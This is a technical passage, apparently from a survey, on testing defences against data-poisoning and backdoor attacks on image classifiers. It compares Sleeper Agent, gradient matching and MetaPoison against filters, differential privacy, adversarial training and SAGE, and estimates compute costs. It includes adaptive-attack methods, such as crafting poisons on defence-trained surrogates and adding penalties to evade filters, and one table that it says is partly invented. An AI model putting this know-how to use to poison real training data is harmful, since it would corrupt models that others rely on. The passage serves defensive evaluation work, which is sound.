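$$s(O\to O)-s(O\to D)=\big[s(O\to O)-s(D\to D)\big]+\big[s(D\to D)-s(O\to D)\big].$$

The first bracket is the protection that remains when the attacker trains the surrogate with the defence. The second is the transfer gap from ordinary to defended training, which an informed attacker can close. This gap can be negative, because some defences make crafting harder when the attacker builds them into the surrogate. The attacker would then do better to use an ordinary surrogate, so the tester should judge the defence by $s(O\to D)$.

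### A test grid with three factors

The surrogate's architecture may also differ from the victim's, which gives three factors: whether the victim is defended, whether the surrogate has the victim's architecture, and whether the surrogate trains with the defence. The table shows the eight combinations for VGG11 victims. The 75% and 32% are rounded results for Sleeper Agent, and the other six numbers are invented.

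| Surrogate | Surrogate's training | Undefended VGG11 victim | Defended VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | Ordinary | 75% | 30% |
| VGG11 | With the defence | 60% | 65% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 32% | 28% |
| ResNet-18 | With the defence | 30% | 31% |

Suppose poisons crafted on an ordinary ResNet-18 succeed 32% of the time on undefended VGG11 victims and 28% of the time on defended ones. The defence has lowered the success rate by 4 points. A tester who compared the 28% with the published 75% would attribute a 47-point drop to the defence, when 43 of those points come from the poisons transferring poorly between architectures.

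A tester who crafts on VGG11 avoids this mistake but can still overrate the defence. When the surrogate is trained without the defence, the poisons' success rate falls from 75% on undefended victims to 30% on defended ones. When the surrogate is trained with the defence, success on defended victims rises to 65%. So 35 points of the 45-point drop are a transfer gap, and the defence reduces an informed attacker's success by only 10 points.

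Poisons crafted on ResNet-18 rarely work on VGG11 even without the defence, so the defence has few successes to prevent, and the 4-point drop doesn't prove that it is weak. To test a defence against an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture, the tester needs poisons that transfer well to undefended victims, for instance poisons crafted on an ensemble of several architectures.

Testing poisons from a defence-trained surrogate on undefended victims helps check that the poisons were crafted correctly. If the poisons fail on defended victims, either the defence works or something went wrong during crafting. Success on undefended victims rules out the worst crafting errors.

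All eight cells should use the same targets and the same images to poison. Xu and colleagues predict how hard a target is to poison from how clean networks learn it, and their measure worked better at smaller budgets, where poisoning is harder. A defence also makes poisoning harder, so the choice of targets may affect results more for defended victims than for undefended ones. Using different targets matched by predicted difficulty is a poor substitute, because the measure was unreliable on TinyImageNet.

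Small tests can miss the protection. With 20 cases and one victim per case, the difference between 75% and 65% has a standard error of about 14 points, so the test could not reliably detect the 10 points of protection in the example.

### Sleeper Agent against defences

Souri and colleagues tested Sleeper Agent against several defences on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 throughout and ε = 16. The accuracy column gives the victims' accuracy on ordinary test images.

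| Defence | What it does | Attack success (± standard error) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.3% (± 5.9) | 92.3% |
| Spectral signatures | Removes a preset number of images with unusual features | 37.2% (± 10.1) | 89.9% |
| Activation clustering | Removes images that form an unusual cluster inside the network | 15.2% (± 5.4) | 72.4% |
| Differentially private training | Limits the length of gradients and adds noise | 13.1% (± 4.5) | 70.0% |
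| Mixup | Trains on blends of two pictures | 69.8% (± 10.8) | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on pictures altered to mislead the network, by up to 4 per pixel value | 52.8% | 88.6% |
| STRIP | Rejects test images whose predicted class hardly changes when blended with others | 62.7% (± 4.9) | 92.2% |

Spectral signatures had the best trade-off, cutting attack success by 48 points while lowering accuracy by 2.4 points. Activation clustering and differentially private training prevented more attacks but lowered accuracy by 20 and 22 points. Mixup cut attack success by 15.5 points, but with a standard error of about 12 points, so this experiment alone can't establish that it helps.

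Souri and colleagues also tried two defences with adjustable strength. Adversarial neuron pruning switches off suspicious neurons in the finished network. With the defence at its strongest setting, the attack succeeded 3.4% of the time, but accuracy fell to 16.6%, not much better than guessing among ten classes. At the weakest setting, the attack succeeded 51.0% of the time and accuracy was 80.1%. Anti-backdoor learning is meant to make the network unlearn images that look suspicious early in training. After 20 epochs of unlearning, accuracy was down to 64.6% and the attack still succeeded 59.5% of the time.

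They conclude that the defences either fail to stop the attack reliably or reduce accuracy too much. This is fair for most of the defences but rather harsh on spectral signatures, which more than halved the attack's success rate with only a small loss of accuracy.

Souri and colleagues state that they crafted the poisons as usual for the filtering defences. They then trained a network on the poisoned data, used it to find and remove suspicious images, and trained a second network from scratch on the rest. They describe no change to the crafting for the other defences. The results therefore fill only one of the grid's four cells for defended victims, the one with a matching architecture and an ordinary surrogate. An attacker might do better against any of these defences by preparing for it.

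Where a defence acts partly determines how much a training mismatch between surrogate and victim could inflate its measured effect. STRIP doesn't change the victim's training, so such a mismatch can't explain its 23-point effect. Filters keep the training recipe but change the data. Differentially private and adversarial training change every training step, so poor transfer of the poisons from surrogate to victim could explain much of the protection these defences appear to give.

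He et al. tested adversarial training against indiscriminate attacks, again with poisons from ordinary ResNet-18 surrogates, which had not used the defence. One attack that altered every training image cut the victims' accuracy to 21.2%, and adversarial training restored it to 82.0%. When they strengthened the attack with SAPA, accuracy was 10.9% without the defence and 73.2% with it, so SAPA made the attack more effective even against defended victims. Adversarial training on clean data reaches about 85%, roughly 12 points more than the defended victims reached under the stronger attack.

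### Putting the defence into crafting

An attacker can train the surrogate with the defence, include the defence in the crafting objective, or do both. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues included the defence in the objective. They trained ResNet-18 victims with a form of differential privacy, which clips each training gradient to a length of at most 1 and then adds random noise. The noise needed to reduce the success rate of gradient matching below 15% also lowered accuracy by over 20 points.

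Geiping and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knows the noise level. At every crafting step, the attacker clips the poisons' gradient in the same way and adds newly drawn noise before computing the alignment loss. They call this a trivial countermeasure and a good baseline attack against the defence. They don't mention adding noise when training the surrogate.

A short calculation suggests why it may help. Let $c$ be the cosine between the poisons' gradient $g$ and the adversarial gradient, and let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $p$ weights. In a large network the noise is almost orthogonal to both gradients, so the cosine after adding noise is roughly

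$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+p\sigma^2/\|g\|^2}}.$$

With noise, a larger gradient gives a higher cosine similarity, so crafting now favours poisons whose gradients are large as well as pointed in the right direction, up to the clipping limit.

For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and $\|g\|=1$, noise with $\sigma=0.0001$ reduces the cosine by 5%, $\sigma=0.001$ by 71% and $\sigma=0.01$ by 97%. These figures overstate the defence's strength, because the noise partly cancels out over thousands of training steps while the poisons' effect accumulates.

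The tests also used a simplified defence. Geiping and colleagues clip the average gradient of each batch, whereas standard differentially private training clips each example's gradient, which limits how much a single poison can contribute. The countermeasure may not work as well against the standard version.

Adversarial training has a similar weakness. Geiping and colleagues reported in 2021 that an attacker can overcome this defence by sampling adversarial noise and adding it to the poisons during crafting. The added noise helps only when the training allows smaller changes than the attack does. Souri and colleagues tested such a case, with changes of up to 4 in training and up to 16 in the poisons. Their 52.8% may therefore understate what an informed attacker could achieve, although Sleeper Agent might respond differently to the added noise.

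Filters require another approach. Training the surrogate with a filter on clean data changes little, because the filter has no poisons to find. The attacker can instead add a penalty to the crafting objective:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}r(x_i+\Delta_i),$$

where $r$ measures how suspicious an image looks to the filter and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Geiping and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that attackers can defeat any filter in this way, by minimising whatever anomaly it looks for. In practice the penalty may weaken the poisons, so the tester should try several values of $\lambda$ and record both how many poisons survive the filter and how often the attack succeeds.

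Sleeper Agent makes it easy to include a filter, because at each retraining the attacker can run the filter on the current poisoned data and train the surrogate on what is left. Souri and colleagues did not try this.

### A defence tested with defence-trained surrogates

The defence that Geiping and colleagues proposed in 2021 prepares a network for poisoning by poisoning it during training. For each batch, the defender does the following:

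1. Splits the batch at random into pretend poisons, about three quarters of the images, and pretend targets.
2. Chooses a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons.
3. Runs five steps of gradient matching on the current network, so that the poisons push it towards giving the targets the wrong label.
4. Trains the network on the altered poisons and the unaltered targets, all with their correct labels.

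The defender has an advantage here because step 3 uses the network being trained, while a real attacker has to use a surrogate. The defence lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 92.0% to 88.3%.

Geiping and colleagues found that the best way to attack the defence was to train the surrogate with the same defence and settings, then craft the poisons as usual. When they also ran the defence's own poisoning steps during crafting, the attack became weaker, because those steps hid the gradients the attacker needed. Copying more of the defence into the attack therefore doesn't always make the test harder, so a tester should try more than one version.

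The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with a defence trained against the same kind of attack that it faced.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from random weights | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from random weights | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, from pretrained weights | 80% | 0% |
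| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% |

The rows in which the victim trains only its last layer provide the clearest evidence of protection. In these rows, the attacker knew the victim's defended feature extractor exactly, so a mismatch between surrogate and victim can't explain why Bullseye Polytope's success fell from 100% to 10%.

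Differentially private training did much worse in the same setting. Even with enough noise to reduce accuracy to 69.8%, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 85% of the time. At almost the same accuracy, differentially private training had held Sleeper Agent's success rate to 13.1%. The attacks differ, and noise affects fewer parameters when only one layer is trained. Still, one would expect this contrast if part of the protection against Sleeper Agent came from the attacker's use of an ordinary surrogate.

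The 0% for gradient matching also comes from defence-trained surrogates, but it rests on only 20 cases, so the true success rate could be as high as about 17%. The attack was also fairly basic. Geiping and colleagues crafted each set of poisons only once, whereas *Witches' Brew* had kept the best of eight attempts, and they describe no ensembles or retraining on poisoned data. A stronger attack could combine defence-trained surrogates with ensembles and retraining.

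The paper gives no success rate for gradient matching from an ordinary surrogate against the defence, and says only that the defence is exceedingly effective in that case, so the transfer gap can't be calculated. It is probably close to zero, since even the informed attack failed every time.

The MetaPoison result is harder to interpret because Geiping and colleagues downloaded ready-made poisons, whose surrogates had not trained with the defence. The surrogates probably also had a different architecture, since MetaPoison used smaller networks than the ResNet-18 used here. The poisons still worked 69.5% of the time on undefended victims, which rules out a general transfer failure. But the 59.5-point drop on defended victims reflects both the defence's protection and a loss of unknown size from the mismatch between surrogates and victims.

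Convex Polytope did best against the defence. In a setup close to the attack's original one, with a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100, the defence cut its success rate from 90% to 40%. The defence clearly helped, but the 40% figure has a standard error of 16 points, so the remaining risk could be anywhere from small to large.

Geiping and colleagues argue that the defence could only improve if the attacker knew less than in their tests. This is true of the best possible attacker, who can always ignore extra information. It isn't guaranteed for a fixed attack, because training that the attacker didn't plan for can make poisons more effective, as Cutout probably did in He and colleagues' experiments.

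### EPIC, friendly noise and SAGE

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) present EPIC, a defence that repeatedly drops training images whose gradients are isolated from those of other images in their class. They argue that an attack's success depends on only a few of its poisons. When the victim trained from random weights, 8% of the 500 gradient-matching poisons were enough for the attack to succeed, while the other 92% were not.

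Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture, training procedure and defence. But in the gradient matching and Sleeper Agent attacks they describe, the attacker crafts poisons on a clean pretrained model that was apparently trained without EPIC, so the attacks don't seem to use knowledge of the defence. An attack designed for EPIC might craft poisons in small groups with similar gradients, so that none looks isolated.

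*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) describes a defence that adds noise to the training images to break up the sharp regions of high loss that poisons create. The defender optimises part of this noise on a network, and noise made for one architecture also protected others. This result doesn't show whether the attacker's poisons transfer between architectures. A full test would have to record the architectures of the surrogate, the victim and the network that produces the noise, because all three can differ.

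*SAGE* (2026) allows a comparison of several filters. Han and colleagues' method compares every training image with a few images that an expert has checked, by default 20 clean ones and 2 poisons. It removes an image if the checked poisons make up at least half of the similarity-weighted total. A separate network trained on CIFAR-100 supplies the features.

The table shows results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, with 500 poisons and ResNet-18 victims trained from random weights. Deep k-NN removes images whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours, and Meta-Sift ranks images by how clean they appear.

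| Defence | Images removed | Poisons among them | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisons in place, yet the attack's success fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell by almost 5 points, although the filter had removed less than 0.5% of the images. Removing so few images could hardly lower accuracy that much. The most likely explanation is that the defended victims followed a different training recipe from the undefended ones. If so, part of the drop in attack success was not due to the filter.

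Under Yang and colleagues' argument, the 39 poisons might have included all the effective ones, but that would not explain the lower accuracy. Han and colleagues describe a single fixed recipe for the backdoor experiments, in which SAGE lowered accuracy by at most half a point on three of the four attacks. Training a victim on the full poisoned dataset with exactly the same recipe as the defended victims would settle the matter.

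EPIC discarded 40% of the training set but only 12% of the poisons, so the poisons' share of the remaining data rose from 1% to about 1.5%, yet the attack almost always failed. EPIC may have removed the few poisons the attack depended on, or the change in training may have stopped the attack. Removing 20,000 images at random would help separate these explanations. In *Witches' Brew*, the attack still worked after random removals in most of a handful of ImageNet runs, which is slight evidence that losing data was not enough to stop it.

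The evidence for SAGE is firmer, because the number of poisons it finds doesn't depend on how the victim trains. It found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every single-target setting on CIFAR-10. It was less effective against backdoors. Attack success fell from 91% to 13% for Narcissus, whose surrogate trains mostly on public data from outside the victim's training set, but only from 94% to 46% for the most resistant of the other three backdoors.

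None of these attacks tried to evade SAGE. In the single-target tests, the attacker knew the victim's architecture or feature extractor, but crafted the poisons without using the filter. Han and colleagues discuss attacks that would make poisons look more like clean images, or less like each other, but leave testing them to future work. They argue that an attacker would struggle because they wouldn't know the feature network's weights or the checked images.

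Both obstacles resemble the uncertainty about the victim's random seed, and an attacker could handle them the same way. CIFAR-100 is public, and training the feature network took Han and colleagues about 30 minutes. The attacker could train a few such networks, draw many random sets of checked images and minimise the average suspicion score across the networks and sets. The attack would then use one surrogate for the victim and another for the filter, and poisons that evade the surrogate filter might still be caught by the real one. A tester would have to measure this second transfer gap separately.

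### Known defence, unknown architecture

The studies that tested defences do not report results for one important case, in which the attacker uses defence-trained surrogates against a defended victim whose architecture the attacker doesn't know. In their 2021 paper, Geiping and colleagues used defence-trained surrogates, but every network was a ResNet-18. Souri and colleagues also used only ResNet-18 when they tested defences. The study by He and colleagues varied the victim's training method and its architecture, but only one at a time. Han and colleagues let the attacker know the victim's architecture and did not adapt the attack.

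The missing number can't be calculated from the other cells. In the invented grid, training the surrogate with the defence raised success on defended victims from 30% to 65% when the architectures matched. Adding the same 35 points to the 28% for an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate would predict 63% for one trained with the defence, but the grid has 31%. Real results could fall between 31% and 63% or outside that range.

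Poisons crafted on defence-trained surrogates could transfer to unfamiliar architectures better or worse than poisons crafted on ordinary ones. Attacks tend to transfer better from surrogates with smoother loss surfaces, and some defences, such as adversarial training, may smooth the loss surface. But a defence may also leave only weaknesses that are specific to one kind of network, which would make transfer worse.

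A tester with limited time should start with surrogates that have the victim's architecture and are trained with the defence. If a strong attack fails in this setting, it will probably also fail when the victim's architecture is unknown, and a few cases are enough to check. If the attack succeeds, the tester should train surrogates of at least two other architectures with the defence, craft one set of poisons on all of them, and test it on both defended and undefended victims. If success is low only on the defended victims, the defence is the likely reason. If it is low on both, the poisons don't transfer well enough to test the defence.

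## How much computing buys how much transfer

Most of the computing in a poisoning attack goes into training networks, so training epochs are a convenient unit of cost. Let $S$ be the number of surrogates, $E$ the number of epochs for which the attacker trains each one, and $T$ the retraining factor. If each retraining lasts as long as the original training, one set of poisons costs about

$$C=S\,E\,(1+T)+S\,c\,r\,M\,b$$

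epochs. The second term is the crafting itself, with $M$ crafting steps from each of $r$ starting perturbations on a share $b$ of the training images. The factor $c$ compares a crafting step with an ordinary training step on the same number of images.

For gradient matching, $c$ is about 3. As a rule of thumb, computing a function's gradient takes three times as long as computing the function itself. An ordinary training step computes the gradient of the loss, which takes as long as three forward passes. The alignment loss already contains such a gradient, so differentiating it with respect to the pixels takes as long as nine forward passes, or three training steps. With 250 steps and a budget of 1%, crafting adds $3\times250\times0.01=7.5$ epochs per surrogate, which is little next to 40 epochs of training. Running times fit this estimate. The backdoor attack by He and colleagues, which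 retrains its surrogate, took 26 times as long as their single-target attack, which doesn't.

### When the attacker knows the architecture

Souri and colleagues trained and retrained their CIFAR-10 surrogates for 40 epochs at a time. The table shows how much computing their Sleeper Agent settings need with ResNet-18 surrogates and victims, a poison budget of 1% and ε = 16. The fourth column gives the computing needed, including crafting, when the attacker reuses the clean surrogates for another pair of classes.

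| $S$ | $T$ | Training epochs, first set of poisons | Epochs for each further set | Success rate (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 8 | 63.5% (± 6.1) |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 15 | 64.7% (± 5.7) |
| 4 | 0 | 160 | 30 | 74.8% (± 4.1) |
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 168 | 85.3% (± 5.9) |
| 1 | 8 | 360 | 328 | 86.5% (± 6.3) |
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 335 | 87.4% (± 6.2) |
| 4 | 4 | 800 | 670 | 88.5% (± 6.0) |

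(If the experiments followed the printed schedule, which gives nine retrainings for $T=8$, that row costs 40 epochs more.)

Retraining a single surrogate four times takes 160 extra epochs and raises success by about 22 points, or roughly 7 epochs per point. Using four retrained surrogates instead of one takes another 600 epochs and adds 3 points. That would be about 190 epochs per point, but the gain is well within the error and may not be real. Success varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 30 points, so confirming a 3-point gain with independent runs would take about 700 runs at each setting.

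For a similar number of epochs, one retrained surrogate also did better than four fixed ones, though not conclusively.

Extra computing may add so little at the bottom of the table because the attack already succeeds almost as often as it can. Most runs with one retrained surrogate succeed on more than 95% of patched images, and better crafting may not help with the class pairs that remain difficult. The same setting had a success rate of only 37.3% (± 8.3) at ε = 8, and 49.8% (± 6.2) at ε = 16 with 100 poisons instead of 500. Larger ensembles and more retraining could help more under these tighter limits, but Souri and colleagues varied $S$ and $T$ on CIFAR-10 only at ε = 16 and a 1% budget.

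Two settings with the same number of epochs can take different amounts of time. The attacker can train four fixed surrogates in parallel on four GPUs in the time of 40 epochs. Retraining can't start until the current poisons are ready, so one surrogate with $T=4$ takes the time of 200 epochs however many GPUs are free. With four GPUs, four surrogates with $T=4$ take no longer than one.

### Many sets of poisons and many victims

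A tester needs a separate set of poisons for every test case, while an attacker with one goal needs only one set. The tester can train clean surrogates once and use them for every case, because they don't depend on the target, the trigger or the classes. Retrained surrogates can't be reused for the next case, because they have learned from the poisons made for the last one.

Reusing surrogates across cases favours ensembles over retraining. The two attacks take about the same computing for a single set of poisons, but for 24 class pairs, four fixed surrogates take $160+24\times30=880$ epochs, while one surrogate with $T=4$ takes $40+24\times168\approx4{,}070$. The ensemble therefore needs about a fifth of the computing. However, any peculiarity of the shared surrogates affects every case. Repeating a few cases with a second, independently trained ensemble would reveal this effect, which the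 standard error across cases does not capture.

Training the victims can take more compute than crafting the poisons. For each CIFAR-10 case, Geiping and colleagues trained eight victims for 40 epochs each, a total of 320 epochs, while eight restarts of crafting take about 60. Over ten cases with one shared surrogate, victims account for about 83% of the total compute. Halving the number of victims per case would save far more compute than cutting back on crafting, and it would lose little information, since victims that share a target tend to give the same result.

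### When the architecture is unknown

Against unfamiliar architectures, Souri and colleagues got more from mixing surrogates than from retraining one.

| Surrogates | $T$ | Training epochs | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 4 | 200 | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Four, from the two architectures that are not the victim's | 0 | 160 | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Six, from all three architectures | 0 | 240 | 67.3% | 85.4% |

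The mixed ensemble without retraining took less computing than the retrained ResNet-18 and succeeded more often on both victims. Adding two networks of the victim's own architecture took 80 more epochs, or about 3 epochs per point gained, the fewest for any change in either table. An attacker who can narrow the victim down to a few candidates should therefore train a surrogate for each of them before doing anything else.

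Epochs are a rougher measure of computing for mixed ensembles, because an epoch takes more computing on some networks than on others. One epoch on a ResNet-34, for example, takes about twice as long as one on a ResNet-18. A tester who compares mixed ensembles should also record GPU-hours.

Souri and colleagues did not retrain their mixed ensembles, which would have cost 800 epochs with $S=4$ and $T=4$. A much smaller experiment could show whether retraining helps against an unfamiliar victim. At 40 epochs per training run, every setting with $S(1+T)=4$ costs 160 epochs:

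- four fixed surrogates, two from each of two architectures
- two surrogates, one from each architecture, retrained once
- one surrogate, retrained three times.

The second option keeps both architectures and drops only the extra seeds. On matched victims, extra seeds hardly mattered once the attacker retrained. If that also holds for unfamiliar victims, two retrained surrogates should do better than four fixed ones for the same amount of computing. The opposite result would suggest that retraining makes the poisons more specific to the surrogates' architectures.

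### Recounting the cost of MetaPoison

Geiping and colleagues calculate that MetaPoison, with 24 surrogates and 60 updates, takes 8,893 epochs. This includes 253 epochs for training the surrogates beforehand, but that sum is wrong. The numbers from 0 to 23 add up to 276, so the total should be 8,916.

A larger error in the opposite direction makes the formula overestimate the computing required. For each surrogate and update, it counts two look-ahead steps and a clean epoch, and doubles the computing for all three to allow for differentiation, but the attacker differentiates only through the look-ahead steps.

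| Part of the attack | Published count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Training before crafting | 253 | 276 |
| Look-ahead steps and differentiation | 5,760 | 5,760 |
| Clean epoch after each update | 2,880 | 1,440 |
| Total | 8,893 | 7,476 |

Both counts treat each look-ahead step as a pass through the whole training set. Huang and colleagues also get 5,760, but they count forward and backward passes per poison and leave out the clean training. With 500 poisons, MetaPoison takes about 48 times as much computing as an older feature-collision attack that needs 12,000 passes per poison. The older attack passes only the poisons through the network, which adds up to 6 million image passes, or 120 epochs, while MetaPoison also passes the 49,500 clean images through each time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the two attacks need about the same amount of computing, which is misleading because they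 compare only the passes per poison.

Clean training makes up almost a quarter of the recounted total, and an attacker can do it once and save the checkpoints. Loading them cut the crafting time for 500 poisons on a small network from about 6 GPU-hours to 5.

Counted the same way, gradient matching with one surrogate and eight restarts takes about 100 epochs, roughly 1/75 as much computing. It also did far better on ResNet-18 victims, so much more computing did not make up for a weaker crafting objective.

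### ImageNet

On ImageNet, differences in computing time determine which attacks a tester can run at all. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet for a ResNet-18, whereas their own attack took less than four GPU-hours. Dividing 500 GPU-days by MetaPoison's 8,893 epochs gives about 1.35 GPU-hours per epoch, which can be used to convert the other attacks' epoch counts to GPU-hours.

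| Attack | Networks the attacker trains | Epochs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | None (downloads one) | Under 3 | Under 4 |
| Sleeper Agent, $T=2$ | One downloaded network, retrained twice for 80 epochs | 160 | About 215 |
| MetaPoison (estimate) | 24 staggered surrogates | 8,893 | Over 12,000 |

The figure for Sleeper Agent leaves out crafting and assumes Geiping and colleagues' hardware. Souri and colleagues had newer GPUs and probably needed less time. Retraining twice doubled their success rate, though the poisoned data may not be the reason. Correcting the count for MetaPoison lowers its estimate to about 420 GPU-days, which is still more computing than most testers have.

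The figure of four GPU-hours assumes that someone else has already trained the surrogate. If no public pretrained network exists for the tester's data, the tester also has to train one, which takes about 54 GPU-hours for 40 epochs on a dataset the size of ImageNet. Training each victim takes the same amount again, more than ten times the computing needed to craft the poisons. Training several victims per case therefore takes a lot of computing, and Geiping and colleagues trained only one.

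They also used no ensembles on ImageNet because of the computing needed for training, but public libraries offer many pretrained architectures, so a mixed ensemble can be assembled without any training. Crafting on four downloaded networks of similar size would take under 16 GPU-hours, less than a third of the time needed to train one victim. Downloads are less useful for an attacker who knows the architecture and wants several copies trained from different seeds, because libraries usually offer only one or two sets of weights per network and dataset.

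### Does an exact gradient improve transfer?

The attacker could also use the computing to get a better gradient instead of training more networks. Engstrom and colleagues' method differentiates through a complete training run. For a run of $n$ steps, it needs $1+\log_k n$ training runs per gradient and stores about $k\log_k n$ training states, where the user chooses $k$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, it needs four training runs per gradient and stores about 30 states instead of 1,000.

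The poisoning experiment used a short schedule of 12 epochs. At four runs per gradient, each update of the poisons would take 48 epochs, and 50 updates would take 2,400. The epoch count understates the computing required, because the method also has to differentiate every training step, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. The total is less than MetaPoison requires but at least twelve times what one Sleeper Agent surrogate with $T=4$ requires. With 40-epoch schedules, it would more than triple.

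An exact gradient for one random seed would invite the overfitting that Huang and colleagues warned about. Engstrom and colleagues avoid this by training a new network for every update, with new random weights and a new order of the training images. Each gradient is then exact for one seed, and the seeds change throughout crafting. In the notation for the attacker's real problem,

$$\nabla_\Delta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_s(\Delta))\big]=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\Delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_s(\Delta))\big],$$

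so the gradient for a randomly drawn seed $s$ is correct on average. The attacker covers many seeds without keeping an ensemble. MetaPoison also resets its networks, but its two-step look-ahead gives a biased gradient however many networks the attacker averages over.

The equation holds only for the variation that the attacker samples. If every run uses the same architecture and settings, the average gives no information about other recipes. In the available evidence, the poisons kept about 70% of their effect when moved from the smoothed routine to standard training. But the two routines were similar, so this is little evidence of how well poisons transfer to an unknown architecture.

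A more exact gradient therefore improves the poisons for the kind of training run the attacker simulates, and any transfer beyond that has to come from simulating other kinds. The attacker could draw a new architecture as well as a new seed for each update, which would take no extra computing per update if the networks are of similar size. But the gradients would be noisier, and every architecture would need its own smoothed training routine. Engstrom and colleagues suggest using small proxy models to reduce the computing, but a proxy is a surrogate with a different architecture, so it would bring back the transfer problem.

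### Surrogates trained with a defence

If an epoch with the defence takes $d$ times as much computing as an ordinary one, the training term becomes $S\,E\,d\,(1+T)$. The values of $d$ below are estimates based on the number of passes each defence requires.

| Defence | $d$ | Epochs for a 40-epoch surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting suspicious images at test time | 1 | 40 |
| Clipping each batch's gradient and adding noise | About 1 | About 40 |
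| Filtering with a network trained on the same data | 2 | 80 |
| Adversarial training with seven attack steps per batch | 8 | 320 |
| Simulated poisoning with five crafting steps per batch | About 12.5 | About 500 |

The filter doubles the computing because it requires training two networks. Standard differentially private training takes more computing than the version in the table because it clips each image's gradient separately. The last row is the defence that Geiping and colleagues proposed in 2021. Its five crafting steps on three quarters of each batch take as long as $5\times0.75\times3=11.25$ ordinary passes, and the targets' gradient and the training step add about 1.25.

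These factors multiply the computing needed for retraining. One surrogate with $T=4$ would need about 2,500 epochs' worth of computing under simulated poisoning, compared with 200 under ordinary training. The computing needed to train defended victims rises by the same factor, so an 80-epoch victim would need about 1,000 epochs' worth.

Imitating the defence during crafting, as Geiping and colleagues did with gradient noise, can take much less computing because it requires no new surrogate. The tester should try such a shortcut first where one exists. If it defeats the defence, the tester does not need surrogates trained with the defence.

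### How to spend a fixed budget

With a limited number of epochs, a tester can spend them in this order:

1. **Victims and cases.** Decide how small an effect the test has to detect, and reserve enough epochs for defended and undefended victims in that many cases.
2. **Improvements that need no extra networks.** Craft for the full 250 steps, match the victims' data augmentation and, for a backdoor, choose the images with the largest gradients. SAPA adds only one further gradient per surrogate.
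3. **The defence.** Imitate it during crafting if possible. Otherwise, train one surrogate with it, and keep an ordinary surrogate for comparison.
4. **Architectures.** If the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, train one surrogate for each plausible candidate before adding a second seed of any.
5. **Retraining or more seeds.** For a backdoor, retrain up to four times. For a single target, add up to three clean surrogates that all cases can share, because retraining has given mixed results there.
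6. **More cases.** Spend whatever remains on new targets or class pairs, not on raising both $S$ and $T$.

Suppose the tester has 10,000 epochs to test a filter against a backdoor attack on a known architecture. With one surrogate and $T=4$, running the filter at every retraining, each case takes 320 epochs for retraining, 8 for crafting, 80 for an undefended victim and 160 for a defended one, so the tester can run 17 cases. If success varies across cases with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of each success rate is about 7 points. With four surrogates, the tester can run only 6 cases and the standard error rises to about 12 points, while Souri and colleagues could not distinguish the improvement in the attack from zero.
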